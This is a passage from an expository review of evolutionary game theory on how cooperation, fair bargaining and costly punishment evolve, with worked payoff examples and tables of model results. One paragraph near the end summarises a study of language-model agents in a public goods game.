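The result depends partly on all players updating at the same time. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance had players update one at a time, and defectors took over the grid at the temptation payoff they tested.

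Space also affects how forgiving a strategy should be. When strategies that forgive at random compete on a grid with noise, selection favours ones more generous than Generous Tit for Tat.

### The rule for networks

A simpler condition holds on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. If a cooperator pays c for each neighbour to receive b, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

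The rule assumes a population much larger than k, players who always cooperate or always defect, and weak selection, meaning that the game affects reproduction only slightly. It also assumes death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness.

The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty place. Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours tend to be of the same type. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It therefore gains an extra b, but loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so it has the advantage if b is greater than ck. The rule resembles Hamilton's rule for kin, with 1/k in place of relatedness.

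With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. Axelrod's payoffs don't fit the b and c form, but *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes a structure coefficient, σ, that extends the analysis to other games. For these networks σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), and cooperators are the more common type if σR + S is greater than T + σP. With Axelrod's payoffs, σ must exceed 2.5. A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, meets this condition with a σ of 3, but a network where everyone has three neighbours doesn't, because its σ is only 2.

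The updating rule can matter more than the network. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* compares three rules:

| Updating rule | What happens | Condition for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Neighbours compete for a dead individual's place | b/c > k |
| Imitation | An individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, depending on fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
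| Birth-death | An individual reproduces according to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | None: defection always prevails |

Under birth-death updating, a cooperator helps neighbours whose offspring may replace it, which cancels the advantage of living among cooperators. Death-birth updating differs only in the order of the two steps, and there is often no obvious reason to prefer either rule when the model represents people copying one another.

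Real networks are less regular. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replaced k with an "effective degree" for networks whose connections differ in strength but add up to the same total for everyone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that when some individuals have many more neighbours than others, a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has many neighbours. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the critical ratio is roughly the average number of neighbours if everyone updates equally often. It is lower if well-connected individuals update less often than their neighbours, and higher if they update more often.

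### When neighbours make cooperation harder

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. In this game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. Clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes c in work, which they share if both shovel. The payoffs rank in the same order as in Chicken: b for waiting while the other shovels, b − c/2 for shovelling together, b − c for shovelling alone and 0 if nobody shovels.

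Because shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, cooperators can survive without any population structure. If b is 4 and c is 2, the two types do equally well when two-thirds of the population cooperate. Defectors do better above that share, and cooperators do better below it.

Hauert and Doebeli usually found fewer cooperators in the snowdrift game on a grid than in a well-mixed population, and cooperators disappeared when the cost of cooperating was high. The best move in this game is the opposite of the other player's, so a defector beside a cooperator does well and a cooperator gains little from having cooperative neighbours. Cooperators formed thin, branching clusters instead of the compact blocks that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. A modeller who is unsure which game describes a situation therefore cannot assume that local interaction helps cooperation.

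### Why no strategy is stable

Noise and population structure change how long cooperation lasts, but with enough repetition every strategy remains vulnerable to indirect invasion. For example, unconditional cooperators can spread in a Tit for Tat population, which then allows defectors to invade. García and van Veelen also describe how indirect invasion can lead from defection to cooperation.

Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies the other player's previous move. Among permanent defectors it has no cooperative move to copy, so it always defects and scores exactly as they do, and its share of the population can rise through random drift. A third strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player. When it meets Suspicious Tit for Tat, both cooperate from the second round on, because Suspicious Tit for Tat copies the first cooperative move.

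With Axelrod's payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round, the third strategy earns 27 points against Suspicious Tit for Tat and 8.1 against a permanent defector, while the other players each earn 10. It can invade once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up slightly more than a tenth of the population, so defection, like cooperation, is not permanent.

To test whether such paths matter in practice, García and van Veelen simulated automata with no limit on the number of internal states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change its move or change which state came next. A separate algorithm computed the best possible reply to each strategy to check whether any rival could do strictly better. Large populations spent nearly all their time at strategies where no rival could do strictly better, yet they kept moving between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per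 cent of these moves in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

More intelligent strategies would not end the cycle, because the proof covers every possible strategy, including those no computer could carry out. García and van Veelen concluded that researchers should pay more attention to how new strategies arise, since this affects how much of the time a population cooperates.

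Reports of a stable winner therefore usually depend on a restricted set of strategies. For example, *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* found a stable cooperative mixture in a version of the game where players take turns, but attributed its stability partly to the limited strategy set.

*Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) applies the same analysis to players who can leave their partners. The players looking for a new partner may not be typical of the population. For instance, if cooperators stay together and leave defectors, defectors are overrepresented among those available. Testing whether a strategy is stable then requires working out who is available to whom, as well as how common each strategy is.

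### Ambiguous reciprocity

Most of these models allow only two moves, but people can help one another a little or a lot. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated a game with graded help and found that repetition alone sustained cooperation only when they left out a simple kind of strategy.

Each player has an endowment of 1. The first player gives any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount. The second player then does the same in return. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule that sets each later gift based on the partner's last one. A linear rule needs only two numbers, the reply to a gift of nothing and the reply to a gift of everything. The values in this table are examples.

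| Type of rule | Reply to nothing | Reply to everything | Where two copies end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocity | 0 | 1 | Wherever they started |
| Escalating | 0.4 | 1 | Both give everything |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.8 | Both give nothing |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both give half |

An ambiguous reciprocator gives more than an ungenerous partner and less than a generous one. Many models exclude this strategy because they describe a player's response with a single number, which allows escalation or de-escalation but not both. Efferson and colleagues saw no biological justification for excluding it, because a small change to an escalating or de-escalating rule can produce an ambiguous one.

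A calculation for long matches shows how these rules can undermine cooperation. Suppose everyone escalates and gives everything, so each player earns 2 points per exchange. An escalator that gives 0.4 when its partner gives nothing cuts its gift by 0.6 for every unit its partner withholds. Since gifts double, the partner saves 1 point by withholding a unit but loses 1.2. If the escalator gives 0.6 in reply to nothing instead, the partner loses only 0.8 and gains by withholding. The ambiguous player in the table earns about 1.92 points against the first escalator and 2.07 against the second.

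When the whole population gives everything, nobody withholds, so the two escalators behave identically and selection favors neither. The population drifts from the safe escalator to the vulnerable one, which lets ambiguous strategies invade. De-escalating strategies then replace the ambiguous ones, and giving collapses. Ambiguous strategies never remain common, so an observer who sees only the final population would have no evidence that they mattered.

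Efferson and colleagues ran fifty simulations for each of 936 combinations of assumptions, with populations of 40 groups of 24. When a single number defined the response, repetition supported cooperation under a wide range of conditions. When two or more numbers defined it, cooperative strategies often invaded but never lasted. Neither increasing the number of exchanges from 100 to 1,000 nor quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them made much difference.

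Another test added competition between groups, in which a richer group could replace a poorer one. When every game was played only once, this competition alone supported cooperation only if three conditions held: few individuals could move between groups, the richer group was very likely to win, and migration came before the game, so that the gains stayed in the group that produced them.

Repetition and group competition together produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition let escalating strategies spread within groups, and competition removed groups in which giving had begun to collapse. This happened even though only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies was between groups. The combination did not always succeed, but it worked under many conditions where neither mechanism worked alone, including when players made mistakes.

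Players evolved to cooperate mostly with insiders. They opened generously and escalated within their own group, but opened with little and de-escalated with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when members of two communities in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played the game once for real money. This result fits the combined model better than either mechanism alone, but it is indirect evidence about evolution, because local norms about how to treat insiders and strangers could produce the same behaviour.

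### Design choices and their effects

| Design choice | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Adding occasional mistakes | Lowers it among Tit for Tat players; forgiving strategies limit the loss |
| Adding about 1 per cent Tit for Tat at the start | Raised it in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation |
| Letting players respond to their own last move | Generally raises it, especially if the cost is less than half the benefit |
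| Allowing random replies | Raises it for players who respond only to the other's last move, if cooperation is cheap; otherwise mixed |
| Favouring mutants with nearly fixed replies | Raises it at intermediate costs if mistakes are very rare |
| Fixed neighbours in the prisoner's dilemma, death-birth updating | Raises it if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours |
| The same network with birth-death updating | No gain: defection prevails |
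| Fixed neighbours in the snowdrift game | Often lowers it |
| Well-connected players updating less often than their neighbours | Raises it |
| Unlimited strategies and long runs | Produces cycles of cooperation and defection |
| Graded help with ambiguous strategies | Lowers it to almost nothing under repetition alone |
| Group competition combined with repetition | Raises it within groups under many conditions |

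## Evolving fairness in bargaining games

Players in a bargaining game both gain from an agreement, but they have to settle how much each gets, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma decide whether to cooperate. Researchers have tried to evolve equal splits in two bargaining games. Equal splits are difficult to evolve in the ultimatum game because a player has to give up money to punish an unfair offer. They evolve more easily when two players divide a cake by stating their demands at the same time, though the result depends on how players are paired.

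### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, which is played only once, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible.

People behave differently. *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* (2013) summarises thirty years of research covering hundreds of games in different countries. Proposers offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average, and about half of responders rejected offers below 30 per cent.

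A simplified version of the game shows why evolution has trouble producing this behaviour. The players divide 10 points, and the proposer can offer only 5 or 2. Some responders accept either offer, while others reject the low one. The table lists the proposer's points first.

| | Responder accepts anything | Responder rejects low offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Proposer offers 2** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

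If a share r of responders reject low offers, offering 2 earns the proposer 8(1 − r) points on average. Offering 5 always earns 5, so the fair offer earns more when r exceeds 3/8. But a responder gives up 2 points with each rejection, and rejecters never earn more than other responders. Selection can therefore reduce their share or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it.

Suppose proposers and responders form separate populations that follow replicator dynamics, with half the proposers making fair offers and half the responders rejecting low ones. Fair offers rise to 57 per cent in two generations. But by then only 35 per cent of responders are rejecters, less than the 3/8 needed for fair offers to keep spreading, so fair offers begin to decline. If 90 per cent of responders are rejecters at the start, low offers fall below 1 per cent within three generations, and 86 per cent of responders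 would still reject them.

Nothing maintains the rejecters in that second population, although it looks stable. When all offers are fair, both types of responder earn the same, so their shares can drift. Whenever a mutant proposer makes a low offer, the rejecters lose points. Once their share falls below 3/8, low offers spread and the remaining rejecters disappear. Tit for Tat players also lose the ability to retaliate when nobody defects, but retaliating against a persistent defector earns them a point per round, while rejecting a low offer earns nothing.

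Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, reached the same conclusion for a population in which everyone plays both roles. They also considered whether responders could benefit from rejecting low offers because it hurts a competitor. If a responder rejects 2 points out of 10, the responder loses 2 points and the proposer loses 8. This works only in very small groups, because in a group of N players, rejection benefits the responder only if the offer is below 1/N of the total. Rejecting 2 out of 10 therefore helps in a group of four but not in a group of six.

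*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* likewise finds that selection alone leads responders to accept every positive offer, and considers what changes if players can commit in advance. In other models, rejection persists because of mistakes, reputation or chance.

### Noisy responders

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995) used a pie of 40 units. Proposers could offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. All strategies were equally common at the start. Under ordinary replicator dynamics, proposers ended up offering 9 units, or 22.5 per cent of the pie.

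Gale and colleagues added noise to test whether this outcome would last. A small fraction of each population confused the game with another one and learned a strategy at random. The final offer depended on which population made more of these mistakes.

| Relative noise | Most common final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Responders at least ten times as noisy as proposers | 9 |
| Both equally noisy | 7 |
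| Proposers ten times as noisy as responders | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers at least a hundred times as noisy | 1 |

Noise among proposers keeps producing low offers, and responders who reject them give up points. Noise among responders keeps some rejecters in the population, and if there are enough of them, proposers score less with low offers than with higher ones.

Gale and colleagues had reason to expect responders to be noisier than proposers, because people probably take less care when little is at stake, and a responder deciding whether to accept a tiny offer has almost nothing to lose. When they made noise depend on the stakes, responders became 2 to 3.5 times as noisy as proposers. The final offer was 9 for all sixteen combinations of settings they tried.

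They also solved a reduced game with a pie of 4 and offers of 2 or 1. Fair offers could survive only if responders were more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. For the pie of 10 above, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7.9. Noise helps here because it pulls the share of responders who reject low offers towards one half, which is more than enough to sustain fair offers. If a low offer were so profitable that 60 per cent of responders had to reject it, this kind of noise could not sustain fair offers.

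Gale and colleagues warned against giving much weight to the 20 per cent figure, because other kinds of noise gave different offers. But making most of the noisy players favour an equal split had almost no effect. Responders who insisted on half earned too little to become common. The model therefore explains why proposers offer more than the minimum, but not why people offer 40 to 50 per cent. Gale and colleagues suggested that people bring norms into the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where power is usually more evenly divided.

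### Reputation

In Nowak and colleagues' model, proposers can learn what a responder has accepted before. Suppose that, with the pie of 10, proposers who normally offer 5 sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, so they offer that responder 4 on average. Rejecters then earn 1 point more than other responders from these proposers, but 2 points less from proposers who always offer 2. Rejecters do better overall if more than two-thirds of proposers are of the first kind. Selection can then maintain the rejecters instead of leaving their numbers to drift.

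The full simulation had 100 players, each with a maximum offer and a minimum demand. In every generation, each player made and received an average of fifty offers. A fraction w of the population learned of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally they tested a responder with a slightly lower offer. Players left offspring in proportion to their points, with small random changes to both numbers.

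When w was zero, offers and demands stayed close to zero. As w increased, they approached one half, with demands slightly below offers. This is indirect reciprocity applied to bargaining, because a player who rejects a low offer gives up a payoff now but gets better offers from others later.

The result was an equal split partly because Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies whose offer and minimum demand added up to no more than the whole sum. Without this limit, well-informed proposers have to give responders almost everything, because the responder's known minimum in effect becomes the offer. Reputation gives responders bargaining power, and the restriction stops them from using it to take more than half.

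### Weak selection and mutation

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) found that fairness could evolve without reputation under weak selection, meaning that payoffs have little effect on who reproduces. The simulations used a Moran process with 100 players, who all played one another in both roles. Occasionally a mutant with a random offer and demand joined the population. Each simulation lasted 100 million generations.

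When mutations are rare, selection favours players who reject low offers. At most two strategies are then present at a time, so a strategy succeeds by outscoring its current rival. Suppose one strategy offers 4 points out of 10 and demands at least 4, while its rival offers and demands 2. The rival accepts the offer of 4, but the fairer strategy rejects the offer of 2, so neither earns anything from the second game. The fairer strategy wins by 6 points to 4, although each would have earned 10 in two games against its own copy.

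A strategy with a higher demand beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. If a strategy offers and demands a share x, its average lead over a random rival is x(1 − 2x) as proposer and x(1 − x) as responder. The total, 2x − 3x², is greatest when x is one third.

Frequent mutations favour generous offers. With many random strategies present, a responder accepts an offer of p with probability p, so the proposer earns p(1 − p) on average and does best by offering one half. The best minimum demand is zero because rejecting an offer only loses money.

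Intermediate mutation rates combine these effects. For N players and a mutation rate u, the most common strategy under very weak selection is

offer = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu), minimum demand = 1/(2 + Nu),

provided that Nu is at least 1. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 2 per cent, the offer is 37.5 per cent and the minimum demand is 25 per cent. Both are within the range of averages that Rand and colleagues collected from human experiments, which was 30 to 50 per cent for offers and 20 to 35 per cent for demands.

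The match requires the right amount of randomness, because strong selection drives both numbers towards zero. The simulated offers varied more than people's do, and some were above half, which is rare in experiments. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) also found that weaker selection generally favours fair strategies, in a model where proposers and responders belong to different species.

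Rand and colleagues tested their explanation on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Those who found it harder to tell who was successful in their daily lives, a stand-in for weak selection, offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable, a stand-in for frequent mutation, offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the model. But each measure was a single survey question, and distrusting first impressions is only loosely related to living among people who change their behaviour at random.

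### Dividing a cake

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a simpler bargaining problem devised by the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Nobody has to choose whether to punish a greedy player, because incompatible demands fail automatically.

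Demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this game, but a stable mixture of other strategies can keep it from spreading. Suppose half the population is modest and demands one third, while the other half is greedy and demands two thirds. Modest players always get their third. Greedy players get two thirds in half their meetings and nothing in the rest, so they also average one third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages one quarter, so the strategy cannot spread, even though everyone would earn more if the whole population adopted it.

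Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, measured how often this happens when players divide ten dimes. They ran replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting populations. The last column follows because greedy and modest players earn the same in a stable mixture.

| Final population | Number of runs | Average payoff in dimes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
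| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 | 1 |

Fair division was the most likely result, but the population ended in an unequal and wasteful mixture in 38 per cent of runs. Occasional experiments with new demands would eventually move it out of that mixture. The economist Peyton Young showed that if such experiments are very rare, a population spends nearly all its time at the equal split in the long run. Reaching it can take a very long time, however. In a population of 10,000 where a third demand 6 and the rest demand 4, at least 1,334 of the players demanding 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same time to escape the mixture. If each had a 1 per cent chance of trying it, only about 33 would do so in a typical generation.

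Skyrms found a faster escape by making players somewhat more likely to meet their own type. If a type makes up a share p of the population, a correlation of e raises its chance of meeting itself from p to p + e(1 − p). This helps players who demand half, because they earn more with one another than any other type earns with itself. In the version with demands of one third, one half and two thirds, a correlation of 0.2 practically eliminated the unequal mixture. Skyrms suggested that this might begin to explain our concept of justice.

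### The dispute over correlation

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms's result depended mostly on the correlation, which he had not justified. Relatives may meet more often than strangers, but Skyrms also wanted his model to cover people who choose their strategies deliberately. Such people would not all look for their own type, since modest players get their third from anyone and greedy players have good reason to avoid one another.

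They therefore gave each type its own correlation in a simulation with a finite population. The table shows the effect of separate correlations, calculated for a very large population. It gives the expected payoff of a newcomer who demands half among modest and greedy players, who each average 0.33.

| Who meets whom | Modest share of the population | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings are random | 50% | 0.25 |
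| All types favour their own by 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players favour their own | 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair players favour their own, greedy players avoid theirs | 37.5% | 0.25 |

In this calculation, fair newcomers can spread if the correlation exceeds 1/6 when all types favour their own, but it must exceed 1/3 when only fair players do. Greedy players who avoid one another can cancel the benefit to fair players entirely.

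The simulations gave the same result. When only fair players sought their own type, some starting populations again ended in the unequal mixture. The set of such populations grew by about 67 per cent when greedy players also avoided one another, and by roughly another 13 per cent when being selective about partners carried a penalty. Modest players never incur this penalty because they have no reason to be selective.

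Alexander and Skyrms replied with a model that assumed no correlation. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid similar to Nowak and May's. Each player divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than it had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after an average of about sixteen generations. In every run where it failed to take over, fewer than seventeen players had demanded half at the start.

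To find out whether the grid or the copying rule was responsible, they ran 10,000 trials of each variant. Fair division took over in 9,972 trials with fixed neighbours, but in only 6,833 when players received new random neighbours in each generation. A less extreme copying rule gave similar results in both cases, so the higher rate came from the fixed neighbours, not the copying rule.

Fair division spreads because greedier players at the edge of a fair group cannot gain a lasting advantage. Inside the group, a fair player earns 5 dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A player just outside who demands 6 faces three fair players and gets nothing from them. Even if its other five neighbours all demand 4, it earns only 30, so no fair player copies it. A player who demands 9 can earn 45 from five neighbours who each demand 1, and its neighbours copy it. But the copies then make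 incompatible demands on one another, and the fair group soon regains the lost ground.

Correlation arises here because successful strategies spread to neighbouring squares, so players end up beside others like themselves. This answers the complaint that Skyrms had imposed correlation from outside, but not the point about choosing partners, since greedy players on the grid cannot move away from one another. The reply is most convincing for communities where people deal with and imitate the same neighbours. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* raises a separate problem for the genetic interpretation, arguing that the picture changes greatly once a model includes the genetic basis of these dispositions.

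### Equal splits and a concern for fairness

A strategy can demand half without involving any idea of fairness. Alexander and Skyrms deliberately chose a case where neither player has a special need or claim, so that fairness requires an equal split. If one player had baked the cake or the other were starving, many people would no longer consider half the fair share. The evolved strategy would still demand half, because it has no information about work or need. D'Arms and colleagues seriously doubted whether a tendency to demand half amounts to a concept of justice.

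Fair splits can also evolve from unfriendly motives. When mutations are rare in Rand and colleagues' model, rejecting low offers succeeds because it hurts the rival more than the responder. In *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, Zhang and Fu (2018) found that spite helps fairness evolve in the ultimatum game, while altruism hinders it. Altruists who accept every offer let proposers profit from making low ones.

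Gale and colleagues thought that talk of fairness mostly comes after the behaviour. They cited an experiment on Nash's game in which the researchers initially steered groups towards different divisions. Afterwards, the typical demand a group had settled on predicted well what its members called fair. Gale and colleagues concluded that evolutionary models should explain the behaviour first and the stories people tell about it later.

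They also pointed to the Best Shot game, in which two players can contribute to something that benefits both, but only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes little, the second does best to contribute more, which leaves the first with 3.7 and the second with 0.4. People came close to this unequal result in experiments, even though they reject similar inequality in the ultimatum game. A general taste for equality does not easily explain this difference, but learning might, because contributing more would benefit the first player only if about nine in ten second players refused to contribute. By contrast, fair offers in Gale and colleagues' reduced ultimatum game earn the proposer more once a third of responders reject low ones.

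Some models let the concern for fairness itself evolve. In *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023), players bid for shares of a prize of unknown size. Some players cared only about their own payoff, while others also disliked unequal shares. The second type bid less, so their bids were less likely to exceed the prize, and they earned more on average. But this advantage was not robust to even slight uncertainty about the opponent's type.

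A concern for fairness would also affect behaviour outside bargaining. Rand and colleagues cite an experiment in which people paid to make other people's randomly assigned incomes more equal. An evolved strategy that consists only of an offer and a minimum demand cannot produce this behaviour, because it has no rule for a player who is neither proposer nor responder.

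## Evolving punishment in public goods games

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game punishes one person, the proposer. Retaliation is harder to target in larger groups. If one member of a hunting party does nothing and the others respond by staying at home, they also punish each other. Researchers have therefore studied games in which players can pay to fine particular members of their group. Fines can make cooperation worthwhile, but researchers using evolutionary models have to explain why anyone would pay to impose them and why punishers would fine only those who fail to cooperate.

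### Contributions, fines and free-riding on punishers

In a public goods game, each member of a group can contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the members, including those who gave nothing. Suppose five players can each contribute one unit and the experimenter triples the total. Each contributed unit returns 3/5 = 0.6 to the giver, so a player ends up 0.4 units better off by keeping it, whatever the others do. Each player gains 2 units if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does. If only four contribute, they gain 1.4 each and the fifth player gains 2.4.

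Contributing becomes the better choice if a defector (a player who gives nothing) can expect fines of more than 0.4. In the next table, each fine takes 1 unit from the defector and costs the punisher 0.3. The group has two players who only contribute, two who contribute and punish, and one defector.

| Player | Share of the pool | Contribution | Fines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 2.4 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
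| Punisher | 2.4 | −1 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Defector | 2.4 | 0 | −2 | 0.4 |

The defector would have gained 2 by contributing, so the fines remove the incentive to defect. But the punishers earn less than the contributors, who benefit from the fines without paying to impose them. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as another public good, which others can exploit. If players copy whoever scores best, contributors replace punishers, and defectors can then return.

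Altruistic punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to penalise someone who harmed the group, with no later gain to the punisher. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) quotes Andrew Colman's remark that researchers seemed to have replaced the problem of explaining cooperation with that of explaining altruistic punishment.

### Competition between groups

In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed that competition between groups could preserve punishers. They simulated 128 groups, one of which consisted entirely of punishers at the start, while the others consisted of defectors. Each period had four steps:

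1. Members decided whether to contribute, at a cost of 0.2.
2. Punishers fined the defectors in their group. A defector lost 0.8 times the share of the group that punished, and a punisher paid 0.2 times the share that defected.
3. Each member met another, usually from the same group but occasionally from a different one, and was more likely to copy that person's strategy if it had earned more.
4. Groups were paired at random, and a small proportion of the pairs fought. The group with fewer defectors was more likely to win and replace the other.

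Players also occasionally switched strategies at random. Cooperation lasted only in very small groups when there were no punishers. Adding punishers let it last in considerably larger groups, although frequent copying between groups still destroyed it in the largest.

The difference arises because a punisher's disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rare, while a contributor's does not. A contributor in a group without punishers always earns 0.2 less than a defector. A punisher earns 0.1 less than a contributor when half the group defects, but only 0.004 less when 2 per cent do, because there are few defectors to fine. Even weak competition between groups can offset such a small disadvantage. When Boyd and his co-authors made punishers lose a fixed amount regardless of the number of defectors, punishment no longer helped.

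The explanation therefore works only if punishers lose little payoff once punishment has succeeded. A group that needs permanent monitoring is closer to the fixed-cost version. The model also assumes that groups with fewer defectors win conflicts, and cooperation survives more easily when conflicts are frequent.

### The option to stay out

Another solution is to let players abstain and take a small, safe income, as Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) did in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*. This requires no competition between groups. In the five-player game, a player who abstains earns 1 unit, which is more than the 0 each player earns when everyone defects but less than the 2 each earns when everyone contributes.

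Abstainers help cooperation by making groups smaller. If only two of the five players take part, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the giver, so contributing pays for itself. A defector still earns more than a contributor in the same group, but contributors can earn more on average across groups. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5:

| Group | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns |
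|---|---|---|
| 8 contributors, 2 defectors | 3 | 4 |
| 2 contributors, 8 defectors | 0 | 1 |
| Average over both groups | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Most contributors are in the first group and most defectors in the second, which reverses the comparison.

The result is a cycle. Defectors spread among contributors, abstainers replace defectors, and contributors then do well in the small groups that form among abstainers. As contributors multiply, groups grow and defectors again do better than contributors. In the standard version of the model, all three types average exactly the abstainer's income over the long run, so players gain nothing from the public goods game.

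The 2007 model added punishers, using the fines from the earlier table. The population had 100 members, and mutations were very rare. The table for this model gives a single mutant's chance of taking over the population and omits transitions with a negligible chance.

| Current population | Mutant | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Defector | 8% |
| Defectors | Abstainer | 25% |
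| Abstainers | Contributor | 7% |
| Abstainers | Punisher | 7% |
| Punishers | Contributor | 1% |
| Contributors | Punisher | 1% |

When there are no defectors, punishers and contributors earn the same, so a single mutant of either type has only a 1 in 100 chance of taking over a population of the other by luck. Punishers were the hardest population to replace, so the population spent 72 per cent of its time as punishers, 14 per cent as contributors, 9 per cent as abstainers and 5 per cent as defectors.

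When Hauert and colleagues made participation compulsory, defectors dominated almost all the time, even if the population started with punishers. A lone punisher among four defectors loses 0.4 by contributing and another 1.2 by fining them all. A punisher among abstainers has nobody to fine, so punishers can become common before defectors arrive.

Stricter punishment did not improve the result. Fining contributors who failed to punish made little difference, because contributors, punishers and defectors were rarely present together. Fining abstainers cut the punishers' share of the time from 72 to 40 per cent, because a rare punisher then gave up some of its own payoff to fine nearly everyone it met. The model gives less reason for optimism about problems that nobody can opt out of, such as protecting the climate.

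### How punishment can stabilise harmful norms

Boyd and Richerson had already found in 1992 that punishment could stabilise cooperation "or anything else", in the words of their paper's title. Their model included "moralists", who cooperate, punish defectors and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Because contributors who leave punishment to others are punished too, nobody gains by deviating from the moralists' strategy once it is common.

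Punishment can sustain behaviour even if it benefits no one. Suppose the experimenter halves the contributions instead of tripling them. Each unit contributed then returns only 0.1 to the giver, and if all five players contribute, each loses 0.5. In a group of five moralists, a player who stops contributing saves 0.9 but receives four fines of 1 unit each, so everyone keeps contributing even though it leaves them all worse off. The same calculation applies to a painful ritual or a rule against trading with a minority, so the stability of a norm is not enough reason to call it moral.

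Stability also does not explain how the norm became common, since a rare moralist would have to punish nearly everybody. Henrich and Boyd showed that a slight tendency to copy the majority can keep punishment going once it is established, but this tendency does not favour helpful norms over harmful ones. The freedom to leave favours helpful norms, because a player who can abstain and earn 1 unit will do better than members of a group who each lose 0.5, unless the group can punish people for leaving.

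In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) produced a harmful norm of this kind with language-model agents. Each of six agents received 10 tokens a round and could contribute them to a pool that grew by half. An agent could also spend a token to take 3 from another. An evolutionary search tested written sets of rules and kept those that gave the group a high score for productivity and survival, with a penalty for free-riding. The resulting rules told agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to punish those who did not. Other groups of agents wrote their own rules by proposing amendments and voting on them.

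Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier without changing the evolved rules.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules agreed by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, contributions destroyed value, but the evolved rules still required them and fell from the best score to the worst. The voting agents knew the current multiplier and could adapt, but they never proposed costly punishment in thirty runs across three environments. The search found costly punishment easily because it selected one set of rules for the whole group. No agent could gain by keeping the rule to contribute but dropping the rule to punish, so free-riding on punishers never arose.

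People may be less willing to enforce arbitrary norms than the moralists in Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment. If this holds more widely, cooperative norms have an advantage that the model leaves out, although people can still disagree about what counts as defection.

### When punishers target contributors

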